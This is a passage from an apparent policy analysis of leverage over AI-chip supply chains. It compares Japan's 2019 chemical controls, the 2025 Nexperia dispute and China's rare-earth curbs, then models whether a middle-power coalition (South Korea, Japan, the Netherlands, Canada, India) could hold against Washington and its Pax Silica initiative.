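The most informative outcome would be an explicit European threat, such as slower servicing for fabs that make chips for American companies. If Washington then granted an exemption, it would mean the Dutch had more leverage in 2023 than anyone noticed and lacked only the will to use it. If Washington responded with tariffs or a halt to Cymer's deliveries and the Dutch gave way, it would mean the deciding condition was the ability to withstand escalation.

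## Three times a critical supply was cut

Japan restricted supplies to South Korea in 2019, and China did the same to the Netherlands and the United States in 2025. Japan's pressure mostly failed, while China's worked within weeks. The Dutch quarrel with Washington does not show what happens when a supplier cuts off an ally, because the Dutch government has never withheld ASML's machines or engineers from one.

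### Japan's chemicals, 2019

In July 2019 Japan stopped allowing bulk licences for exports of three materials to South Korea and began to require a separate licence for each contract. The materials were photoresist; hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays. Japan dominated photoresist production and made about 90% of the world's fluorinated polyimide and 70% of its hydrogen fluoride, according to *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Tokyo said that Korea did too little to prevent the resale of sensitive goods. Seoul saw the controls as punishment for 2018 rulings in which South Korea's Supreme Court ordered two Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during colonial rule.

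Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell 83.7% from June to July, The Japan Times (2019) reported. Japan blocked the liquid form for more than four months, but it approved the first photoresist exports in August and fluorinated polyimide in September, according to Haggard and Kim in *Disrupting Supply Chains*. It also took South Korea off its list of trusted trade partners, which meant it could require extra licensing for about half of Korea's imports from Japan, but it never did.

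Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of other products and to other countries up to May 2021. The controls cut the value of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 87.9%, but exports of the other two materials did not fall. Of the photoresists, Japan had restricted only those for EUV machines, and it soon allowed those too, so it never withheld for long the material that Korea would have found hardest to replace.

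Korean chipmakers kept producing. Haggard and Kim found no significant change in their profits between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. The companies bought more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan, and Samsung got photoresist from a Belgian joint venture that was partly Japanese-owned. Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 94.6%, so some of what Korea bought from the United States may have been made in Japan. The Korean government promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to develop 100 key products at home.

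The dispute also hurt Japanese suppliers. Makioka and Zhang looked at four Japanese manufacturers with plants in Korea. The parent companies' sales grew by 16.3% on average in 2018 and then shrank in each of the next three years. Four firms are a small sample, and the pandemic also affected them, but their Korean plants expanded over the same period.

The dispute ended in March 2023, after 44 months. *The Return of Shuttle Diplomacy* (Lee and Lim, 2023) describes how President Yoon Suk Yeol announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the workers with donations from Korean companies. Ten days later Japan agreed to lift the controls, and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Seoul had conceded the original dispute, though 59% of Koreans opposed the plan. The controls probably explain little of the concession, because Yoon wanted Japan as a partner against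 North Korea, Washington had pressed both allies to reconcile, and Korean chipmakers had long since found other suppliers.

South Korea's dependence on Japan fell slowly. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports dropped from 93.2% in 2018 to 77.4% in 2022 (The Asia Business Daily, *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased*). HBM stacking still relies on Japanese materials and machines (TrendForce, *Memory Giant, Fragile Link*, 2025). In September 2026, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo completed a $73 million plant in South Korea (Cheng, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*, 2026).

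The Korean companies that replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride also import their raw material. Tom's Hardware reported that the material's price in April 2026 was as much as 130% higher than at the start of the year, after a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, a mining accident in China and Chinese export restrictions. South Korea had exchanged some of its dependence on Japan for dependence on China.

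### Nexperia's car chips, 2025

Nexperia, a Dutch company formerly part of Philips, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. The United States later put Wingtech on its list of restricted companies, and on 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a company on the list.

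The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to gain the power to block or reverse any company decision that threatened Nexperia's future in Europe. The government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited serious governance failings that might lead Europe to lose important know-how. A Dutch court separately suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all of Wingtech's voting rights in Nexperia under an independent administrator.

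China responded on 4 October by stopping exports of Nexperia's finished chips. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of its European-made chips to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cuts and packages them. Carmakers cannot quickly switch to another company's chips, even similar ones, because they must first test them for safety. By the end of October Honda had stopped a factory in Mexico. Nexperia's Dutch management, in turn, stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

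The Netherlands could do little to retaliate against China. It already sold China no EUV machines, so it could not use its best chokepoint as a new threat. Stopping sales of the older DUV machines would have cost ASML nearly a third of its sales that year. Meanwhile, carmakers in Germany and Japan were running out of chips because of a Dutch decision.

Beijing relaxed its export ban in early November as part of a truce with the United States, according to Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, calling this a gesture of goodwill. By withholding cheap parts, China had got a European government to give up an unusual power within seven weeks. But the Dutch court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

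A year later the two halves of Nexperia are fighting in court. In May 2026 Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of control, and the court later froze 2.1 billion yuan in assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China (Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). On 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech will appeal and says the order has no effect in China (Global Times (2026), *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*).

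Wingtech has suffered badly, with revenue falling by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. But the export ban did very little harm to the Chinese state, which decided to impose it.

### China's rare earths, 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export of these two and five others. In May Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets.

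The United States escalated by raising tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% and later stopping sales of chip-design software to China. By July it had cut most of the new tariffs and allowed the software sales again, in return for faster licences. It also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker AI processor made for the Chinese market. Lutnick described those sales as part of the deal over magnets, so China had regained access to the chips through its control of minerals.

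In October 2025 China added five elements to the list and claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does with its foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States dropped its threat, cut another tariff from 20% to 10% and suspended for a year the rule on subsidiaries that had applied to Nexperia.

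China kept the licences it had introduced in April. On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of the October controls was due to end, China extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The suspension also covers industrial diamonds and some battery technology, and China and the United States are negotiating a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Later in November, after another summit, China extended a pause on separate curbs on mineral sales to the United States (The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026)).

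Global Rift's newsletter *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes such a short extension as a reminder of "who holds the switch". Washington also has leverage, since it can bring back tariffs and export controls. But it has had 20 months to find other suppliers, and its negotiators are still bargaining over the same metals. The Pentagon bought a stake in the American mining company MP Materials in 2025, but new refineries take years to build.

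### Why China succeeded where Japan did not

| | Japan's chemicals | Nexperia's chips | China's rare earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Exports fell within a month, but Korean chip production continued | A car factory stopped within four weeks | A car factory stopped within two months |
| Substitutes | Other suppliers within months | Few that carmakers had already tested | Almost none outside China |
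| Who could endure longer | South Korea | China | China, though both sides suffered |
| What the supplier gained | A settlement after 44 months, mostly for other reasons | Suspension of the Dutch order, but not the company | Lower tariffs, H20 sales and a pause in some US controls |

These results fit the three conditions for leverage that Dylan drew from the ASML talks. Japan failed the condition on substitutes, at least for the one chemical it actually withheld. China met all three conditions against the Netherlands, and it showed that it could withstand escalation against the United States. Rare earths are well under 1% of China's exports, and China does not depend on the United States for its defence.

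The difficulty of meeting the demand also mattered. Karremans could suspend his own order in a day, and Trump could lower tariffs by decree. But a Korean president could not cancel a Supreme Court ruling, so Seoul could hardly have met Japan's demand quickly even if it had wanted to.

### How far the lessons reach AI chips

A demand for access to American models is closer to a demand to reverse the Dutch order than to one to reverse the Korean ruling, because Washington can grant access about as easily as it withdrew it in June 2026. A demand to stop developing superintelligence would be far harder to meet.

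Withholding HBM would cost South Korea more, relative to the damage done, than withholding Nexperia's chips cost China. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a €30,000 car contains €30 of Nexperia's chips, each euro of chips withheld blocks €1,000 of cars. If a $35,000 AI processor contains $3,500 of HBM, each dollar of memory withheld blocks only $10 of processors. On these numbers, South Korea would give up 100 times as much income as China did for the same damage. It would struggle to outlast the United States in a long stoppage, because chips of all kinds were already about a fifth of its exports before the AI boom. However, American developers would also lose months of progress, which the price of a processor does not include.

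Spare parts and repairs for EUV machines resemble Nexperia's chips more closely, because withholding them would cost the seller little compared with the value of the production it would stop. A ban on new machines differs from all three cases, since those buyers needed the goods for current production.

Substitutes would help the buyer less than they helped Korean chipmakers in 2019. Hydrogen fluoride came from several countries, and traders could apparently ship it through a third country. HBM has only three main makers, and a lithography machine weighing many tonnes is hard to reroute unnoticed. The 2019 dispute is weak evidence that chipmakers could cope with a real photoresist ban, because Japan soon approved exports.

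The suppliers of AI chips often depend on China for their own supplies. In January 2026, China tightened exports of tungsten products to Japan. Japanese companies turn tungsten powder into tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit fine metal wiring. Samsung and SK Hynix bought about 80% of the gas they used from Japan, and contract prices rose by 70–90%, according to a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Korean gas makers could fill part of the gap, but they also rely on Chinese powder.

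China has an interest in making its neighbours look vulnerable, so the figures in the Chinese commentary may be exaggerated. But *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma 2026), a report from Hong Kong, also described growing weaknesses in the supply of tungsten for chips. If South Korea or Japan withheld memory or photoresist from Chinese buyers, China could within weeks cut off the raw materials used to make them. If they withheld these products from American buyers, they would need China to keep supplying the raw materials during a dispute with the United States, which protects them.

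## Whether a coalition would hold

South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands would struggle to hold out alone against Washington, so the more ambitious plans for middle powers rely on several of them acting together. Washington's obvious reply is to offer one member a separate deal for leaving the common position. In *Europe 2031*, the EU never begins to retaliate, because the Netherlands and six other governments won't support it.

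### When a member stays

A member has reason to stay in a coalition as long as this holds:

share of the joint gain − cost of membership ≥ separate deal − losses from leaving

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five countries threaten to withhold chip supplies until Washington guarantees them access to its best models. The guarantee would be worth $20 billion to each country and would cost Washington $100 billion in total. Retaliation and lost sales would cost each member $8 billion. A member that left would lose $3 billion of trade and goodwill with the others.

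Each member then gains $12 billion by staying (20 − 8) and will leave for any deal worth more than $15 billion (12 + 3). If one of the five makes the memory chips and the threat fails without them, Washington can pay that country just over $15 billion instead of conceding a total of $100 billion to the five, and the other four get nothing.

The other members could try to outbid Washington. If they gave the memory maker their entire net gain of $48 billion, staying would be worth $60 billion to it, and Washington would have to offer more than $63 billion. That would still cost Washington less than conceding. Washington would outbid the coalition because the members would together spend $40 billion to win the concession, while only $3 billion holds the memory maker in place.

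A demand that cost Washington less would change this. American companies want to sell their models anyway, so a guarantee might cost Washington only $10 billion, which would be less than the cost of buying off the memory maker. This is another reason to make a narrow demand, such as early access for cyber-defence agencies, unless American security officials would be very reluctant to grant it.

A coalition would also be more likely to hold if two of its members could each stop chip production alone. South Korea could do so by withholding memory chips, and the Netherlands could do so more slowly by withdrawing ASML's engineers. Washington would have to buy off both, which would cost a little over $30 billion.

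These prices hold only if the members trust one another. If the plan needs all five countries and each of the other four has a 90% chance of staying, the chance that all four stay is 66%. The memory maker's expected gain then drops from $20 billion to about $13 billion, so Washington can buy it off for about $8 billion. A rumour that one member is negotiating with Washington therefore lowers the price of buying off each of the others.

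### Stakes that members cannot withdraw

To guard against defection, *The Moonshot* proposes that members commit most of the project's money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a way that Leicht says a defector could not take back. Members would also own shares in the lab, with limits on how early they could take their money out.

Suppose each member in the example first pays $30 billion into a joint project and gets the value back only if it stays and the project succeeds. The table shows what Washington would have to offer the memory maker if the coalition needs all five members.

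| Chance that each of the other four stays | Price without a stake | Price with a $30 billion stake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15 billion | $45 billion |
| 90% | $8 billion | $28 billion |
| 80% | $3 billion | $15 billion |

The stake makes defection much more expensive, but it also makes joining riskier. At 90%, a country that pays in $30 billion can expect to lose about $5 billion overall, because another member's departure could wipe out its stake. The most it would sensibly pay in is about $15 billion, and a stake of that size raises the price of buying it off from $8 billion to about $18 billion. Stakes therefore work best among countries that already trust each other, or when each member's payment makes the others more confident.

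Leicht's plan has a budget of about $500 billion. If the EU, Canada and Australia paid in proportion to their economic output, Canada's share would be about $45 billion, and it would have to commit more than $22 billion of that before the coalition produced a model. Cash in a joint account is easy to lock up, but if Canada hosted a data centre in Alberta, it could leave the coalition and keep the building and the chips in it. Spreading the compute across many countries, as Leicht suggests, would satisfy national treasuries but would also let each host keep its part of the compute if it left.

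### Why security guarantees matter

Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would be reliable members of a coalition, because they need American protection and Washington could offer them separate deals. Britain is the easiest target for such a deal, since it is the ally most likely to meet American security requirements. Washington could offer it large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Leicht doubts that a British government would refuse this offer, or that it would even join the coalition.

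American military protection is worth more than any of these offers. The United States has tens of thousands of troops in Japan and in South Korea, and Britain's nuclear submarines carry American-made missiles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that South Korea values the American guarantee at $400 billion and sees a 5% chance of losing it by staying in the coalition. That adds an expected cost of $20 billion and turns its $12 billion gain into a loss of $8 billion. It would leave even without an offer, since leaving costs it only $3 billion.

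No European government could make up for this. France and Britain have no forces on the Korean peninsula that would deter the North, and money can't quickly replace such forces. But Washington has its own reasons to keep its bases in Asia, so Seoul and Tokyo might judge the risk to be well below 5%.

American unreliability also helps the coalition. A government that expects Washington to keep its word only half the time would value a $20 billion offer at $10 billion, and in the first example it would turn the offer down. Leicht notes how fast relations between Canada and the United States soured, and thinks more countries might join after "another Fable episode or two". The coalition could admit them later on less favourable terms, but it would have spent its first years without Korean memory or Japanese materials.

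### Pax Silica

Most of the possible members of a middle-power coalition have joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, the EU itself and several Latin American countries signed in June 2026. ITIF counted 25 signatories in August, and Brookings counted 24 in September. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

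In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories promise to cooperate on investment screening, reduce "excessive dependencies" and protect sensitive technology. They also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, and their list of strategic technologies includes frontier models. The text contains no penalties or complaints procedure.

That promise failed its first test. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia had all signed by the time Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners on 12 June, and they lost access like every other foreign country. The cut-off was still in force when the Netherlands signed on 23 June and when the European Commission published a notice of its own signature, dated 25 June. That notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), presents the initiative as good for European business and "tech sovereignty" and does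 not mention the cut-off.

Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, signed the US chip pact during his June trip to lobby against the MATCH Act. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch had attended the launch the previous December but waited to sign with their European partners. The cabinet hoped that looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. Six months after the signing, the bill was closer to becoming law.

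France had opposed the EU joining Pax Silica. Tao (2026), *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that some French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The European Commission replied that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power, and that American strategists find a divided Europe easier to manage.

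The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding and easy to sign, so its many members would not necessarily stand by Washington in a dispute that harmed them. But it may make a separate coalition harder to build. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed a related American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the draft describes signing Pax Silica as a commitment that governments cannot combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had also joined, but the draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover a group made up entirely of American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

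In November ten countries signed a follow-up, the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it creates five working groups and shared definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, but no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to follow, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

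Brookings recommends that middle powers work inside Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's and build separate capacity alongside it. Even so, it expects a hostile reaction from Washington, which could attach conditions to exports of AI processors, tighten the rules in cloud contracts, threaten tariffs on semiconductors or use security ties to discourage members.

Brookings' main proposal for holding the group together is binding, reciprocal public procurement, in which each member's hospitals, railways and power grids buy AI systems from the others. Members would have more to lose by leaving as time passed. A Korean company that supplied German hospitals would lose those contracts if South Korea left, so it would lobby its government to stay. Contracts also benefit members from the first year, whereas a joint lab gives them nothing until it has a good model.

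### AI agents as stand-in governments

Researchers have also begun to simulate coalitions. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play governments, companies and other actors affected by AI policy. Each agent starts with a dated file of its actor's public actions, such as votes, lobbying and company filings, and sees only its own evidence. It can then propose a joint action to another agent, stating what it offers, what it needs in return and why acting together is better than acting alone.

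The agents formed 77 coalitions among 13 actors, and none included members from both sides of the US-China divide. When the researchers told the agents to reach across it, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction and conclude that the divide is a strong default but not a fixed limit.

In a separate run covering 15 laws and policies, agents made 74 coalition proposals. China received the most, with seven, so the agents evidently had reasons to approach a rival. Only 14 of the 74 proposals were matched by one from the other side, forming seven mutual coalitions.

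This is weak evidence about real governments. The language models were trained on a great deal of writing about American and Chinese rivalry, so they may be repeating what commentators write. The researchers scored how well their system predicted which laws pass, whom they affect and who benefits, but did not systematically score the coalitions. In the example they checked most closely, the Nvidia and Microsoft agents each chose the other as a partner for an American research programme. Nvidia did contribute $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, but they and four other firms had committed to the programme separately, without striking a deal with each other.

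The public record also leaves out private negotiations, where Washington would make a separate offer. The simulation tests who teams up, but a coalition of middle powers would depend more on who stays after a better offer. A useful extension would give one agent such an offer halfway through and vary the size of the offer.

### Canada's search for partners

Carney has made the most sustained attempt to organise middle powers. At Davos in January 2026, he called on them to act together and favoured different coalitions for different problems over a single bloc. Such coalitions are easy to join because they require little of their members, who therefore also lose little by leaving.

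In September Carney took the idea to Europe. The United States was introducing 50% tariffs on Canadian goods that week, according to *World Insights* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. *Why PM Carney's trip to Europe this week has just taken on more importance* (Aiello, 2026) reports that trade talks with Washington were at a standstill and that President Trump was still musing about making all of North America American territory. Carney was the first leader from outside Europe the Commission's president had invited to her annual address to the European Parliament. He also spoke there, calling for closer ties "deliberately, systematically and rapidly", according to ABC News' *Canada and Europe 'stronger together,' Carney says amid spat with US* (2026). But he set limits on how far Canada would go, Euronews' *Carney hails EU-Canada alliance but draws lines on membership and sovereignty*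 (2026) reported.

The tariffs have made Canada more interested in a coalition, since it already suffers much of the harm that other allies fear. But the US could offer to lift them, which would cost its government much less than a new subsidy and could be worth more to Canada than guaranteed access to AI. A future Canadian government might well accept.

Canada has also formed a technology alliance with Germany, and the Canadian developer Cohere has joined forces with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Britain and Canada cooperate on AI safety research, and Carney met the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in Liverpool on his September tour. All three countries could gain from these arrangements without provoking Washington, because none of them has promised to withhold anything. The European Future AI Initiative and the Paris call have the same advantage, but they don't commit their participants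 to withholding anything either.

In October Chatham House argued that Britain should convene a middle-power group. The role suits Britain, which has few hardware chokepoints but has a respected testing institute and good relations with most of the other members. Losing Britain to a deal with Washington would also do less damage than losing South Korea, because the group could meet elsewhere but could not replace Korean memory chips. But Britain's close ties to American intelligence might make other members reluctant to discuss a threat against Washington in London.

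| Country | What the coalition would lose without it | What Washington could offer or threaten | What it has done so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Memory, the fastest supply threat outside Taiwan | Protection against North Korea | Founding signatory of Pax Silica |
| Japan | Photoresists, wafers and coating tools | Protection against China | Founding signatory of Pax Silica |
| Netherlands | EUV machines and their servicing | Softer terms in the MATCH Act | Joined Pax Silica while lobbying against the bill |
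| Britain | Model testing and a convener | Data centres, export exemptions, intelligence ties | Founding signatory of Pax Silica |
| Canada | Energy, researchers and political drive | Relief from the 50% tariffs | Seeks closer ties with Europe |
| India | Engineers, users and the population that a treaty needs | Investment and access to models | Signed Pax Silica in February |

The table shows that Canada, the most willing organiser, has no hardware chokepoint, while South Korea and Japan have important ones but need American protection. The Netherlands comes closest to having both a motive and a chokepoint, but its government has so far tried to win Washington's support. Canada is also outside Pax Silica, though it had guest status at the launch. Bean notes that critics fault the initiative for excluding Canada and Mexico.

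### South Korea and India

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have both technical ability and room to manoeuvre between the United States and China. Tran argues that uncertainty about AI encourages them to delay choosing a side, because nobody knows which country's technology or rules will prevail and an early choice could lock them into the wrong system. They therefore hedge, side with a superpower only on some issues, and try to shape common standards. Since neither superpower can easily check the other's AI, a trusted state with good auditors and certifiers could also mediate between them.

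South Korea's conduct partly fits this description. It signed both American-led declarations, but its government pays for a competition among domestic groups to build a national model. Brookings cites ministry figures showing eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. The Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones, but they give Seoul something to fall back on if Washington cuts off access again. Having them makes South Korea less dependent on American AI and gives it less reason to risk its alliance for guaranteed access.

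A coalition could ask South Korea for something short of an embargo. Seoul could promise not to sell American companies more memory to replace supplies that another member had cut off, or agree to buy AI services from the group. It could present either to Washington as ordinary commercial policy. But such a small commitment would put little pressure on Washington.

India has also moved closer to the United States while keeping its freedom to choose. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026 during the global AI summit it hosted in New Delhi, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The title quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative. Four months later the US government cut off India, along with everyone else, from Anthropic's new models, but India still signed the San Francisco Declaration.

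India may have decided that non-binding declarations bring investment and attention while requiring little in return, and that it can abandon them if they start to harm its interests. By the same reasoning, it would probably attend the meetings of a middle-power coalition, but it would want a large and early return before giving up anything in its relationship with the United States.

This matters most for the treaty that Conjecture and ControlAI propose, which would struggle to reach its population threshold without India. If India stayed out, four other large countries would all have to join, so Washington could block the treaty with good offers to India and to whichever of the four was easiest to win over.
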